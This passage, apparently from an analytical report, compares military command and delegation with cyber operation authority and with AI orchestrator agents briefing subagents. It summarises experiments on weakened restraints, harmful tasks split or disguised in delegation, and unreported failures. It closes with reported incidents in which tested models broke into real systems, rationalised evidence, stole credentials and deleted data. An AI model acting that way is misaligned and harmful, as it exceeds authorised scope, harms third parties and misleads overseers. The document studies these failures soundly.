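A backbrief works best against an ambiguous reference, provided that subordinates name the object in their own words. Lucan could have repeated "the guns" to Raglan without either man noticing the ambiguity. A backbrief is much less effective against a false premise. Medina could have described his plan accurately to Barker without either of them questioning the story about the market. Someone has to check the premise against independent evidence, or at least decide beforehand what the unit will do if it turns out to be false. For My Lai, one sentence about how to treat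 any civilians who had not gone to market would have supplied both that alternative plan and the missing restraint.

A subordinate who has never heard of a prohibition has no reason to ask about it, so whoever holds the list of prohibitions has to send it in a form the subordinate can use when acting. In Kunduz, the hospital was correctly listed in a database, but that did not prevent the strike.

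A substituted target is the last of these changes to appear, often after every briefing has gone well. The subordinate may understand the order, agree with its purpose and know the restraints, and still mistake something else for the target. AI agents sent to break into computer networks have made this mistake too. Rechecking the order only confirms that the intended target is legitimate. The check has to start from the object the subordinate is about to act on and work back to the authorisation, early enough for someone to answer before the action.

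## How are offensive cyber operations commanded today?

In the United States and Britain, ministers, senior officials and senior commanders decide whether an offensive cyber operation goes ahead, which systems it may touch and what effect it may have. Operators mostly decide how to carry out the technical steps. They have less freedom than B Company's commander, who could block a gorge instead of taking a hill. An operator who finds that the intended server has gone would normally need new approval to attack a different one.

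### From political approval to the keyboard

JP 3-12, the US joint manual on cyberspace operations, requires a properly coordinated military order for every offensive mission. Under the standing rules of engagement, most weapons may be used unless forbidden, but a team needs an order before it may attack a foreign network. The manual's 2018 edition also calls for planners to consider scope, rules of engagement and measurable objectives carefully.

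Approval for significant cyber operations no longer always has to come from the president. President Obama's 2012 directive, PPD-20, required presidential approval for any cyber operation likely to have significant consequences, such as deaths, serious damage or retaliation against the United States. In August 2018 President Trump replaced it with NSPM-13, which is still secret. The Pentagon's general counsel, Paul Ney, said in a 2020 speech that NSPM-13 allows the president to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the Secretary of Defense for time-sensitive operations. PubKGroup's *Biden Administration Reconsidering "Unprecedented" Authorities for Military Cyber Operations* describes this as the power to start operations without first asking the White House. The Biden administration reviewed the memorandum, and press reports in 2022 indicated that the Pentagon would keep most of its powers.

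NSPM-13 therefore moved some decisions from the White House to the Pentagon and Cyber Command, the military headquarters for cyber operations. Several levels of command remain between Cyber Command's commander and an operator. The table simplifies the path because the exact thresholds are secret.

| Level | What it usually decides |
|---|---|
| President and National Security Council | Which powers to delegate, and whether to approve operations that fall outside them |
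| Secretary of Defense | Whether to approve operations within the delegated powers, or who else may do so |
| Cyber Command | The order for the operation, the targets, and coordination with other agencies |
| Task force or service cyber headquarters | Which team takes which targets, and when |
| Team and operator | The technical steps against an approved target |

A newer programme lets private companies conduct operations but keeps approval central. Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) reports that on 12 August 2026 Trump authorised vetted American contractors to act against foreign criminal groups under federal direction and control. Two co-directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, oversee the programme, according to Paul, Weiss' *White House Establishes Program*. The companies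 need express written approval before they cause any effect on a target, a procedure that *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime* compares to the one in NSPM-13. Snell & Wilmer's *White House Memorandum Establishes Framework for Private Sector Participation* explains that the government must also write detailed procedures for identifying targets, reviewing operations, coordinating with other agencies and reporting.

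Britain's National Cyber Force, a partnership between the armed forces and the intelligence agencies, described how it works in *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023). It commits to operations that are accountable, precise and calibrated, meaning that planners assess and control their effects. It works under ministers and within the laws that govern the intelligence services, and an independent commissioner and a parliamentary committee oversee it. It often aims for what it calls cognitive effect, which means disrupting or manipulating an opponent's information so that the opponent loses confidence in its systems or behaves differently. An operator can see that a server has stopped responding but not that a terrorist group has begun to distrust its own messages, so someone with access to wider intelligence has to judge whether such an operation is working. The paper describes no operation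 in detail, and an organisation's public account of its own restraint is weak evidence of how it acts under pressure.

### Why approval stays near the top

Access to someone else's network can take months to gain and can be lost overnight if the owner updates the software or replaces a machine. Causing visible damage usually reveals the intruder. If other teams use the same method elsewhere, defenders who discover it may shut them out too. One operator's decision to act can therefore harm the whole force's operations, and the operator has no way of estimating how much.

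Another agency may also be using the target system to gather intelligence. JP 3-12 requires planners to weigh the lost intelligence against the military gain. In a 2008 case that the Washington Post reported in 2010, the US military dismantled an online forum that the CIA and the Saudi government had set up to watch extremists. The CIA objected, but American commanders believed that some of the forum's users were planning attacks on US troops in Iraq. The operation also disrupted more than 300 servers in Saudi Arabia, Germany and Texas.

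A team that had found the forum by itself could hardly have known that an ally ran it. Officials from several agencies discussed this operation beforehand. Central approval ensured that somebody weighed the intelligence loss, but it did not guarantee the right decision, and the review prevented neither the loss of the forum nor the damage to other servers.

Some effects spread much further. In June 2017 Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, destructive malware aimed at Ukraine. It spread by itself to companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk, without an operator choosing most of the victims. The White House later put the damage at about $10 billion.

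Even a precise operation may take place on a neutral country's territory. JP 3-12 divides cyberspace into blue areas, which the United States or its partners protect, red areas, which an adversary controls, and grey areas, which are everything else. Control here means the ability to direct a system to the exclusion of others, so a militant group that rents an account on a German company's server is operating from grey space. Governments disagree about what international law allows there. Britain has argued that no separate rule of sovereignty forbids intrusions that fall short of unlawful intervention, while France holds that an unauthorised intrusion may violate its sovereignty. A team that enters such a server may commit its government to one side of that disagreement.

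### Operation Glowing Symphony

In November 2016 Cyber Command attacked Islamic State's media network. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, obtained some of the documents about the operation through freedom of information requests and published them in 2018 and 2020.

The planning began much as it would have for a ground operation. In April 2016 the staff prepared a mission analysis briefing on cyber support for the campaign against Islamic State. On 5 May, Cyber Command issued a tasking order that set up Joint Task Force Ares under Lieutenant General Edward Cardon, who also led the Army's cyber forces. Later orders changed parts of the first. Each level's purpose also served the one above it. The coalition wanted to defeat Islamic State, Ares was to fight it in cyberspace, and Glowing Symphony was to deprive it of the accounts and servers it used to publish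 propaganda. Within that operation, each team had particular accounts to enter.

Censors removed most of the target limits from the released papers, but people who took part described one in *How The U.S. Hacked ISIS* (2019), a report by Dina Temple-Raston for the American broadcaster NPR. ISIS files often sat on commercial servers next to other customers' data. Before the task force could go ahead, it had to show its superiors that it could remove the ISIS material and leave the rest alone. This demanded more than a backbrief, because the subordinates had to explain how they would respect the limit and also prove that they could.

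Coordination with other agencies caused the most trouble. According to a Washington Post report of May 2017, the servers were in about 35 countries outside the war zone. The CIA, the State Department and the FBI wanted to tell the host governments, partly because they depended on those governments' cooperation. Pentagon officials worried that a warning would leak and the group would move its files. The United States notified about 15 countries and acted in five or six. The dispute reduced the operation's scope more than any operator's decision could have.

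Cyber Command assessed its own operation after 30 and 120 days. It considered the operation a success and the most complex of its kind it had carried out, but recorded difficulties with coordination and deconfliction (keeping friendly forces and agencies from interfering with one another). Some officials told the Post that the gains were temporary because the group restored its material or moved it elsewhere.

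NPR's account shows what operators may decide for themselves. While entering one account, a team met a security question that asked for the name of the user's pet. An analyst who had followed the man for a year called out "1257", the answer he used for everything, and it worked. The order could not have included that detail, and nobody had to ask a general for permission to use it. Higher authorities had already approved the target and the effect, and the team's improvisation changed neither.

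### Mission command or detailed command in cyberspace?

Supporters of mission command in cyberspace mostly argue that it lets forces act faster. An opening in a network may last hours, while approval can take weeks or months. General Paul Nakasone, who took over Ares in late 2016 and later led Cyber Command, argued in *A Cyber Force for Persistent Operations* (2019) that American forces have to contest their adversaries continuously instead of waiting for an attack. A force can hardly do that if senior leaders must approve each move.

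They also argue, as Moltke did, that the person closest to the action knows more than the commander. The operator sees how the target network is built and what its defenders are doing, which a senior official reading a summary does not. Major Cody Nichols, a US Air Force cyber officer, adds that the need to act when cut off from headquarters has been constant throughout his career, including in the cyber missions he has led. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (2026), he proposes extending mission command to units of AI agents.

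Many cyber operators work in the same building as their commander, who can look at their screens, whereas Moltke's distant commanders were hard to reach in time. Lost communications are a stronger reason for mission command in small units near the front, and in software planted in a network with no connection to the outside.

Operators may understand a server better than anyone else, but they also lack information that headquarters has, such as which allied agency is reading the server's traffic and what the State Department has promised the country where it is located. B Company's commander could judge most of the consequences of mining the gorge by looking at the ground and reading the brigade's end state, but an operator can't learn about an ally's access or a diplomatic promise by looking at the server.

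Lennart Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) gives another reason for caution. He argues that attackers who gain speed, intensity or control in a cyber operation tend to lose some of the other two. If so, faster approval would have drawbacks even if everyone involved had perfect judgement, because hurried operators know less about the systems they are about to affect. This argument supports slow preparation more than central command, since a team with wide discretion could also prepare slowly.

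Supporters of delegation and supporters of central control are partly talking about different decisions. The case for delegation is strongest for timing and technical method, while the case for central control is strongest for targets, effects and the use of scarce access. A commander can therefore delegate timing and method and still decide the rest. JP 3-12 allows something similar in defence, where commanders may authorise actions in advance for people or software to carry out once particular conditions occur. Advance authorisation could also work in attack if planners can describe the conditions precisely enough. Nobody has published a comparison of operations before and after NSPM-13 that would show whether faster approval led to better results or more accidents.

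### Autonomy policy and the cyberspace exclusion

American policy on autonomous weapons does not cover cyberspace. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the January 2023 reissue of Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities".

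The exclusion dates from the directive's first version, in 2012. Nextgov's *Pentagon exempts cyber weapons from collateral damage directive* (2012) interpreted it as permission for less human control over systems that deploy malware. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes Michael Horowitz, the official then responsible for the policy, as saying that other policies already governed cyber systems and the department saw no need to add a cyber requirement to this one. His explanation fits the text better, because an exclusion from one directive does not by itself permit anything. But several of the other policies are secret, so outsiders cannot check whether they are as strict.

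The department's ethical principles for AI still apply to its AI capabilities generally. They require, among other things, that people can disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour. The exclusion removes more specific duties:

- An autonomous weapon must complete its engagements within a set time and area and in line with the commander's and operator's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or ask for further input.
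- Most such weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding.
- A substantial change to the algorithms, the targets or the operating environment can require a new review.

The first of these duties is almost the opposite of mission command, which expects a subordinate to look for another way to serve the purpose. It would help protect against substituted targets if applied to an agent inside a network, though somebody would have to replace the geographical area with a list of systems and accounts. The third duty would be harder to meet, since developers may replace an agent's underlying model several times a year.

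On 5 June 2026, Trump ordered a revision of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it so that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", with annual reviews to follow. Nguyen and Horowitz noted that month in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* that nobody outside yet knew what the update would contain. Three days before the deadline, Nichols still described the directive as excluding autonomous cyberspace capabilities. No revised version appears to have been published by early December 2026, so the 2023 text is the latest available and its exclusion still applies.

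Even a published revision might not settle the matter for cyber agents, because NSPM-11 also ordered a separate policy on AI in national security systems and a classified annex, and either could contain rules for them. The memorandum defines the chain of command as a "succession of individuals". If that means people, an orchestrator that writes orders for subagents is not part of the chain, and the human above it is still accountable for those orders.

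Congress has concentrated on physical weapons as well. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a Senate committee's bill that would write the directive's review process into law and require records of the data and logic behind target selection. The bill would also create a command for robotic and autonomous systems, but according to Nichols that command would not cover autonomous cyber capabilities. A letter from Senator Gallego's office (2026) warned the Defense Secretary that a hurried revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian harm, but none of its six questions mentions cyberspace. *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in September that officials had previewed a strategy built around offensive operations, AI and closer ties with industry.

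The Pentagon is already paying for orchestrators outside cyber operations. In January 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, announced a $100 million prize for systems that direct groups of autonomous vehicles. It wants software that people can command "through plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" (quoted in Davidovic, 2026, *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*). "Constraints" probably means limits of any kind. The list resembles an order but leaves out the purpose, so an orchestrator with only those four items would have little basis for choosing an alternative if the desired effect became impossible.

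Davidovic, a philosopher, argues that language-model agents take over initiative and interpretation from the people who are supposed to exercise judgement, so human approval loses much of its substance. She is writing about lethal operations and agents that combine intelligence from many sensors, but her argument also applies to cyber operations where an agent prepares the material that officials read before they approve a target. If the agent misidentifies a hospital's server as a militant group's, an official who sees only the agent's summary may follow every step of the procedure and still approve the wrong target.

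## What is lost when an orchestrator agent briefs subagents?

An orchestrator may omit or distort a purpose or limit when it briefs a subagent, or the subagent may fail to apply one it was given. The subagent's report may also not mention that anything went wrong.

*MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor delegate work to subagents. The main agent starts a subagent by calling a tool, and the text it puts into that call is the brief. The subagent works in its own context window with a restricted list of tools, and adds only its final summary to the main agent's window.

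The saving does not always make delegation worthwhile. Ding and colleagues compared agents working alone with agents that delegated on 166 office tasks, such as preparing a presentation that surveys research papers. Delegation improved results for most of the open-source models, usually at a higher cost. The two closed models, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, cost more and did worse when they delegated.

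| Point of loss | What happens in an agent system | Military counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the brief | The orchestrator omits a limit, weakens it or adds a wrong assumption | Officers rewrite an order for the next echelon, as they did between Barker and C Company's soldiers at My Lai |
| Acting on the brief | The subagent's context window contains the limit, but the subagent does not apply it | A company commander has the intent in writing and does something else, as in about half of Shattuck's episodes |
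| Reporting back | The summary leaves out a failure or a breach | A report up the chain hides bad news, as when Michles reported no dead women or children |

Several experiments from 2026 measure these losses, but none had agents break into a real network. The tasks were office work, software debugging and looking up facts, plus a set of harmful requests, a seventh of them about cyberattacks. The ways limits disappear probably carry over to intrusion better than the exact rates do.

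### Writing the brief

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens to a rule when one agent passes work to another. Suppose an employee wants to send a summary to a vendor before a deadline, but company policy forbids this until the security team approves it, and the team has not. The paper calls such a rule a constraint, but in US joint terms it is a restraint with a condition that lifts it.

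In each of their 1,296 test runs, a reviewer with the full record identified the missing approval, a second model call wrote the handoff, and an executor chose an action from a fixed list. The executor could read the handoff but not the policy. Because the reviewer always spotted the problem, any later loss came from the handoff or the executor. The researchers varied how the second call was to treat the restraint in the handoff.

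| Form of handoff | Handoffs in which the restraint lost its force | Runs with a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Direct state: the restraint copied in full | 0% | 0% |
| Compression that keeps the record's structure | 27.8% | 0% |
| Plan or deadline placed ahead of the restraint | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeated remarks that the risk is low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Approval left for the next agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
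| Multihop compression: a summary of summaries | 97.2% | 31.9% |

Handoffs that weakened a restraint often still mentioned its subject. In the vendor example, the handoff mentions the approval but calls it a formality that should not hold up the deadline, and the executor sends the file. An officer who shortens a ban on artillery fire to "avoid artillery fire near the pumping station" weakens the order in the same way.

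Summarizing summaries removed the most restraints, but leaving the approval to the next agent led to nearly twice as many forbidden actions. An executor responsible for handling the approval may find it easy to decide that none is needed.

Two features of the design affect these figures. A single model response simulated all the "hops" in the multihop condition, so no text passed through a series of agents. The executor was also instructed to trust the handoff and not to let mere caveats stop it. An executor instructed to be more suspicious would presumably have taken fewer forbidden actions.

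Models also differed greatly. Across all conditions, GPT-5.4-mini weakened the restraint in 22.7 percent of its handoffs and never took a forbidden action, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro in thinking mode weakened it in 64.8 percent of runs and took a forbidden action in 58.3 percent. The pattern also appeared when the researchers ran the stages as separate agents in two common software frameworks, though with only eight runs per condition in each.

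An orchestrator can also make a brief worse by adding to it. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) asked four models to look up sets of facts on the web, such as the release years of five books. In one arrangement, a single agent did all the searching. In another, an orchestrator without web access had to send each item to a subagent running on the same model. Both arrangements averaged 77 percent correct on facts from before the models' training ended. On newer facts, the single agents scored 75 percent and the delegating agents scored 66 percent.

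One reason was that orchestrators filled out their briefs with guesses. When asked about *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez, GPT-5 told its subagent to find the release year of a song with the same title. The subagent returned the song's correct release year, 2015, so checking its work against the brief would have found nothing wrong.

In another case, GPT-5's brief described a 2026 novel, *The Calamity Club*, as a film. The subagent's searches returned the book with the correct year three times, but the subagent guessed 1913 and the orchestrator accepted that answer. The false premise persisted despite the evidence against it, as the story about the market did at My Lai.

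When GPT-5 had to delegate and specified in its brief what kind of work a title was, it was right 93 percent of the time for older books and 6 percent for new ones. Like new books, the details of a particular company's network are usually missing from a model's training, so an orchestrator's guesses about them could be just as unreliable. But forbidding all additions to the brief would also rule out helpful ones. In one case, an orchestrator correctly named a book's author, which helped the subagent find the right book.

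### When the purpose disappears from the brief

A brief may also hide the task's purpose. In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 49 harmful requests, first as single agents and then as orchestrators that could pass the work to a subagent running the same model. The subagent received only the orchestrator's instruction, not the original request or the orchestrator's reasoning. The orchestrator's prompt also pressured it to complete the task.

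The orchestrators rewrote the requests very differently. DeepSeek-V3.2 sent 65.3 percent of them to its subagents with the harmful purpose intact. GPT-5 did this with only 2.0 percent, but it sent 69.4 percent in a form that the researchers' automated judge classified as cleaned up. DeepSeek fully complied with 30.6 percent of the requests as a single agent, but when it delegated, its subagents fully executed 77.6 percent. GPT-5's figure rose from 22.5 to 36.7 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 20.4 to 4.1 percent because it mostly refused to delegate.

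These figures somewhat overstate the harm, because Ying and colleagues count a task as fully executed when the subagent carries out the instruction it received, even if the orchestrator had removed the harmful part. Cleaned-up instructions could account for all of GPT-5's 36.7 percent, but for at most 24.5 points of DeepSeek's figure, because DeepSeek cleaned up only that share of the requests. So in at least 53 percent of the tasks, DeepSeek's orchestrator passed on a harmful instruction and its subagent carried it out in full, which is still far more than DeepSeek did alone.

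The researchers also gave the subagents simulated tools, including ones suited to the harmful task. DeepSeek's subagents then made malicious tool calls in 65.3 percent of tasks, GPT-5's in 34.7 percent and Claude's in none. So cleaning up a request did not reliably make it harmless. An orchestrator can divide a harmful job into parts that look innocent, and a subagent given only one part has little basis for objecting. In an authorised operation, a subagent that doesn't know the purpose similarly cannot tell when a step no longer serves that purpose.

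The researchers tried three remedies on DeepSeek and GPT-5:

- Removing the pressure from the orchestrator's prompt cut DeepSeek's full-execution rate from 77.6 to 46.9 percent. GPT-5's barely changed.
- Telling the subagent to decline harmful requests lowered DeepSeek's rate only to 67.4 percent and did nothing for GPT-5.
- Warning the orchestrator that it would answer for whatever its subagents did cut DeepSeek's rate to about 22 percent, but GPT-5's rose from 36.7 to 53.1 percent.

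The warning resembles the military principle that a commander can delegate authority but remains responsible. Ying and colleagues think the warning led GPT-5 to disguise harmful tasks better. But the share of cleaned-up instructions also rose, so GPT-5 may instead have cleaned up more requests, with its subagents then executing the harmless versions. The full-execution rate does not distinguish between these explanations.

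### Acting on the brief

Even if the brief contains every limit, a subagent may stop applying some of them as its context window fills. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) asked 12 models to find out why a web application in a simulation had lost its connection to a cache. Early in the conversation, each model read a policy file with eight formatting rules. Three were requirements ("commission constraints" in the paper, "constraints" in US joint doctrine) and five were prohibitions ("omission constraints" in the paper, "restraints" in joint doctrine).

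At some point between the fifth and the twenty-fifth turn, the model had to write a long report on the incident, and software checked whether it followed the rules. The table gives the share of Mistral Large 3's reports that complied in conversations without extra material.

| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No bullet points | 73% | 33% | 20% |
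| No code blocks | 100% | 77% | 53% |
| No headings | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| No first person | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Never use the word "however" | 100% | 97% | 100% |

The fall from 73 to 33 percent was measured for one rule in one model, though the abstract presents it as a fall in compliance with prohibitions generally. Mistral's compliance fell sharply for two of its five prohibitions and hardly at all for two others. Gamage reports results for individual rules from only three other models. Qwen 3.5 stopped following the ban on bullet points even faster, Nemotron showed no clear trend, and Gemma 4 kept every rule in these conversations. Qwen also broke a requirement, leaving out a compulsory closing marker in more than half its reports at every depth. The rule about bullet points was itself partly a requirement, because it also told the models to use numbered lists.

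So in some models, certain restraints tend to fade while constraints in the same conversation hold. Gamage attributes this to the growing amount of text competing with the policy file for the model's attention. He also acknowledges another explanation, that each time the model includes the incident number, it leaves an example for its next response to copy, while obeying a ban leaves no such example. Once the model breaks the ban on bullet points, its own bullet points become the example.

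Either way, a supervisor could easily miss the loss. By turn 13, all of Mistral's reports included the incident number, but 63 percent of them broke the rule on bullet points. Software that checked only for the number would have missed these violations. A battalion commander has much the same difficulty telling whether B Company knows about the pumping station.

Gamage recommends restating the prohibitions every few turns and claims in the abstract that this restores compliance, but none of the three versions of the experiment tested it. A rule such as "never disclose a password" also might not fade like a rule about bullet points, because models' training reinforces the password rule much more.

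Sun and colleagues tested a kind of restatement. They took 64 handoffs, nearly all of which had weakened the restraint, and put back four items: the order to stop, the missing condition, the person who could lift the restraint, and a permitted alternative. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2 percent to zero. In a companion test, restoring only the order to stop, such as "do not send", also brought them to zero. Restoring only the missing condition, such as "Security has not approved this", which the executor could work around, left them at 73.4 percent.

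Telling the executor to check for authorisation before acting, without repairing the weakened handoffs, cut forbidden actions to 1.6 percent. But the handoffs remained defective, and another agent reading them without that instruction would be just as likely to go wrong. Restoring the original wording protects later readers too, provided somebody still has it.

Delegation may help keep early instructions from fading. In Gamage's data, the amount of text predicted failures, but the number of turns did not. A new subagent's context window is nearly empty, so little text has built up since its limits were stated. But the orchestrator writes every subagent's brief, and it usually has the longest history in the system, which would make it the most likely to neglect an early prohibition.

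### Reporting back

In an experiment by Stojanovska and colleagues, an orchestrator told its subagent to get economic growth figures from the World Bank's website, which refused access to automated visitors. The subagent did not report the refusal, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. Across the experiment, when a website denied access to a page, single agents still got 73 percent of the affected answers right, compared with 54 percent for orchestrators that had to delegate. A single agent could see the refusal and try another source, while an orchestrator depended on the subagent to report it.

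Telling subagents to report every page they could not open helped only one of the two models the researchers tested. GPT-5's accuracy on the growth figures when it had to delegate rose from 35 to 44 percent, still far below the 89 percent it reached alone. The accuracy of gpt-oss-120b, a smaller OpenAI model, fell from 73 to 64 percent. The extra text may have distracted it, but the experiment does not explain the drop.

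Orchestrators sometimes mishandled accurate reports too. One subagent correctly reported that a novel had come out in 2016, but the orchestrator rejected that answer in favor of 2022. Such rejections were rare, at 0.3 percent or less. More often, in 6 to 9 percent of cases, the orchestrator received a correct answer and assigned the same task again. A commander who distrusts a report can likewise ignore it or order a second one.

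These tests measured missing failures rather than concealed breaches, which may be even harder to see in a summary. If the orchestrator in a network test omits the ban on touching the backup servers, a subagent that logs in to one has no reason to mention it. A clean report is also weak evidence that the handoff preserved the restraint. When Sun and colleagues compressed the record but kept its structure, more than a quarter of the handoffs weakened the restraint and the executor still took no forbidden action, so checking only the outcome would have missed those weakened handoffs.

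### How losses build up over several hops

Small losses at each handoff, or hop, can add up to a large one. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, use a simple formula:

loss = 1 − (1 − e)^k

Here e is the chance that a single hop fails to preserve the intent, and k is the number of hops. If e is 0.03, a value chosen for illustration and not measured, each hop has a 0.97 chance of preserving the intent. The chance that the intent survives five hops is 0.97^5, or about 0.859, so the chance of losing it is 14.1 percent. Over ten hops, the chance of losing it is 26.3 percent.

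*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) offers a definition that researchers could use to measure the loss at one hop. An agent does the same work from its predecessor's full workspace and from a summary, and the difference in success rate is the loss from the handoff. The definition also corrects for length, because a full workspace is longer and long texts make agents less reliable. If length made no difference and success fell from 90 percent with the full workspace to 81 percent with the summary, the hop would keep nine tenths of the chance of success, and e would be 0.1.

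Darapaneni and colleagues apply similar arithmetic to authority. Suppose there is an 8 percent chance at each hop that a request exceeds the sender's authority. After eight hops, 48.7 percent of tasks end in an action outside the original authority. If software at each hop cuts requests back to what the sender holds and catches 95 percent of the excesses, the figure falls to 3.2 percent. Under the same principle, American commanders may tighten the rules of engagement but not loosen them. Such a check does not help with a brief that stays within its authority but misstates the purpose.

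Shattuck's experiment with company commanders measured only the link from battalion to company. If a second link, from company to platoon, were equally good and independent of the first, the battalion commanders' figure of 53 percent would fall to about 28 percent (0.53 × 0.53), and the researchers' stricter 34 percent would fall to about 12 percent. Both results depend heavily on the assumption of independence. The table shows how much the chance that intent survives could vary without that assumption, if nobody along the way repairs a loss.

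| Chance that one hop preserves the intent | Hops | Survival if hops are independent | Possible range if they are not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 5 | 86% | 85–97% |
| 97% | 10 | 74% | 70–97% |
| 53% | 2 | 28% | 6–53% |
| 34% | 2 | 12% | 0–34% |

Officers at different levels probably don't fail independently, because the same ambiguous order can confuse both the company commander and the platoon leader. When their failures coincide, more orders survive both links than the formula predicts. Officers also repair losses when they read the intent of the commander two levels up. Finally, Shattuck's rates apply only to moments when the plan no longer fitted.

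Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that agents built on similar models share weaknesses and tend to reinforce each other's errors. An orchestrator and subagents on the same model may all misread a phrase in the same way. Such shared errors can make the average loss along a chain smaller than the formula suggests, but they make widespread failures much more likely. If five subagents each have a 3 percent chance of ignoring a restraint, all five will ignore it together almost never if their errors are independent, but 3 percent of the time if the errors share a single cause.

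The value of e is also unlikely to stay the same from hop to hop. In one of Sun and colleagues' comparisons, a light summary with one simulated hop weakened the restraint in 25 percent of cases. At that rate, the formula predicts about 44 percent for two hops, but the two-hop handoff weakened it in every case. The two conditions also differed in wording and format, so the difference cannot be attributed to the number of hops alone.

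The source each writer works from may matter more than the number of writers. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) examined chains of agents that left short notes for their successors, and found that most of the loss came from writing each note from the one before. Early agents often left out observations whose importance was not yet clear, and later agents could not recover them. When the agents wrote from the full record instead, with the same 300-character limit, the two strongest models regained 70 and 82 percent of the loss in the settings where it was largest. Armies do something similar when a battalion's order quotes the brigade commander's intent word for word.

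## What did intrusion agents do when their brief was wrong or incomplete?

In July and September 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, disclosed four incidents in which models under test had broken into real organisations' systems. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a machine at an invented company and find hidden data, the flag. Their briefs contained a false statement about the internet and did not state which systems were in scope. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives the fullest account, including experiments on how different wording would have changed the models' behaviour.

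### A false premise and a missing scope

All four briefs told the model that it had no internet access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the testing company that built the exercises, left the machines connected to the open internet. The models therefore did not have to escape from anything, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* acknowledges in a correction. None of the briefs listed the systems in scope or restricted where the model could look for the flag.

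Each fault made the other worse. An agent that believes it is offline has no reason to ask which parts of the internet are off limits. The false statement that it was offline was also hard to disprove. Anthropic's first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), points out that designers of such exercises add realistic details on purpose, so a convincing website does little to prove that an agent is online. An agent could even take signs that it was online as support for the belief that it was offline, as with the story about the market at My Lai.

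In each incident, one agent worked without an orchestrator or subagents, and the only handoff that went wrong was between two companies. The incidents show what agents do with a faulty brief from people, but they do not show whether an orchestrator would have caught the false statement, copied it into every subagent's brief or added its own errors.

### How each model responded to signs of a real target

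The four incidents involved seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work. Opus 4.7 carried out four of the runs, all against the same company.

| Model | How it came to leave the exercise | Signs that its target was real | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | It planned to plant malicious software where the invented company would install it | Real domain names, and outside companies installing the software | It called the internet a simulation and continued until the session timed out |
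| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Genuine security certificates and, much later, a real company's name | It decided that the internet was a replica, broke into a neighbouring system, then stopped when it recognised the company |
| Opus 4.7 | It could not find the flag, then came across a real company with almost the same name as the invented one | A live website with real users | It recognised the company as real, assumed it was part of the exercise and continued |
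| Early version of Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target | Machines that might belong to strangers | It tried eight times to give up, then broke into an outside system and continued until it had used up its allowance of text |

Mythos 5 came close to the right answer early on, when it wrote in its reasoning (the text a model produces before it acts) that publishing the software on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then rejected that conclusion, partly because the machines' clocks showed 2026, which it took as proof that somebody had staged the environment. Fifteen outside systems installed the software. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that routinely install new packages to inspect them, but Mythos 5 took them for scripted actors. It used a password from one firm's system to enter that firm's database.

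Opus 4.7 substituted one target for another, as the gunship crew in Kunduz had, but it matched a name rather than a description of a building. It never wrote that the company was simulated. It wrongly reasoned that anything it could reach from the exercise network under the right name must be in scope. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it downloaded users' data and deleted an account.

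Opus 4.6 had a command for ending an impossible task, but an error in Anthropic's software stopped the command from working. The model correctly understood its situation and tried to report it, but nobody was there to receive the report.

### From false belief to biased reasoning

In July Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools.) By this account, the models largely followed their briefs, acting on a false belief that the company called arguably reasonable. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed both operational failures and two faults in the models. The September assessment calls these faults biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively to justify continuing, and recklessness, a tendency to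 press on with a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also conceded that it had been too confident in inferring the models' beliefs from what they wrote.

The main evidence for the change concerns Mythos 5. Researchers showed the results of its actions one at a time to fresh copies of the model and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79 percent of the results likely to be real. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled the evidence as real for only about 1 percent of its actions.

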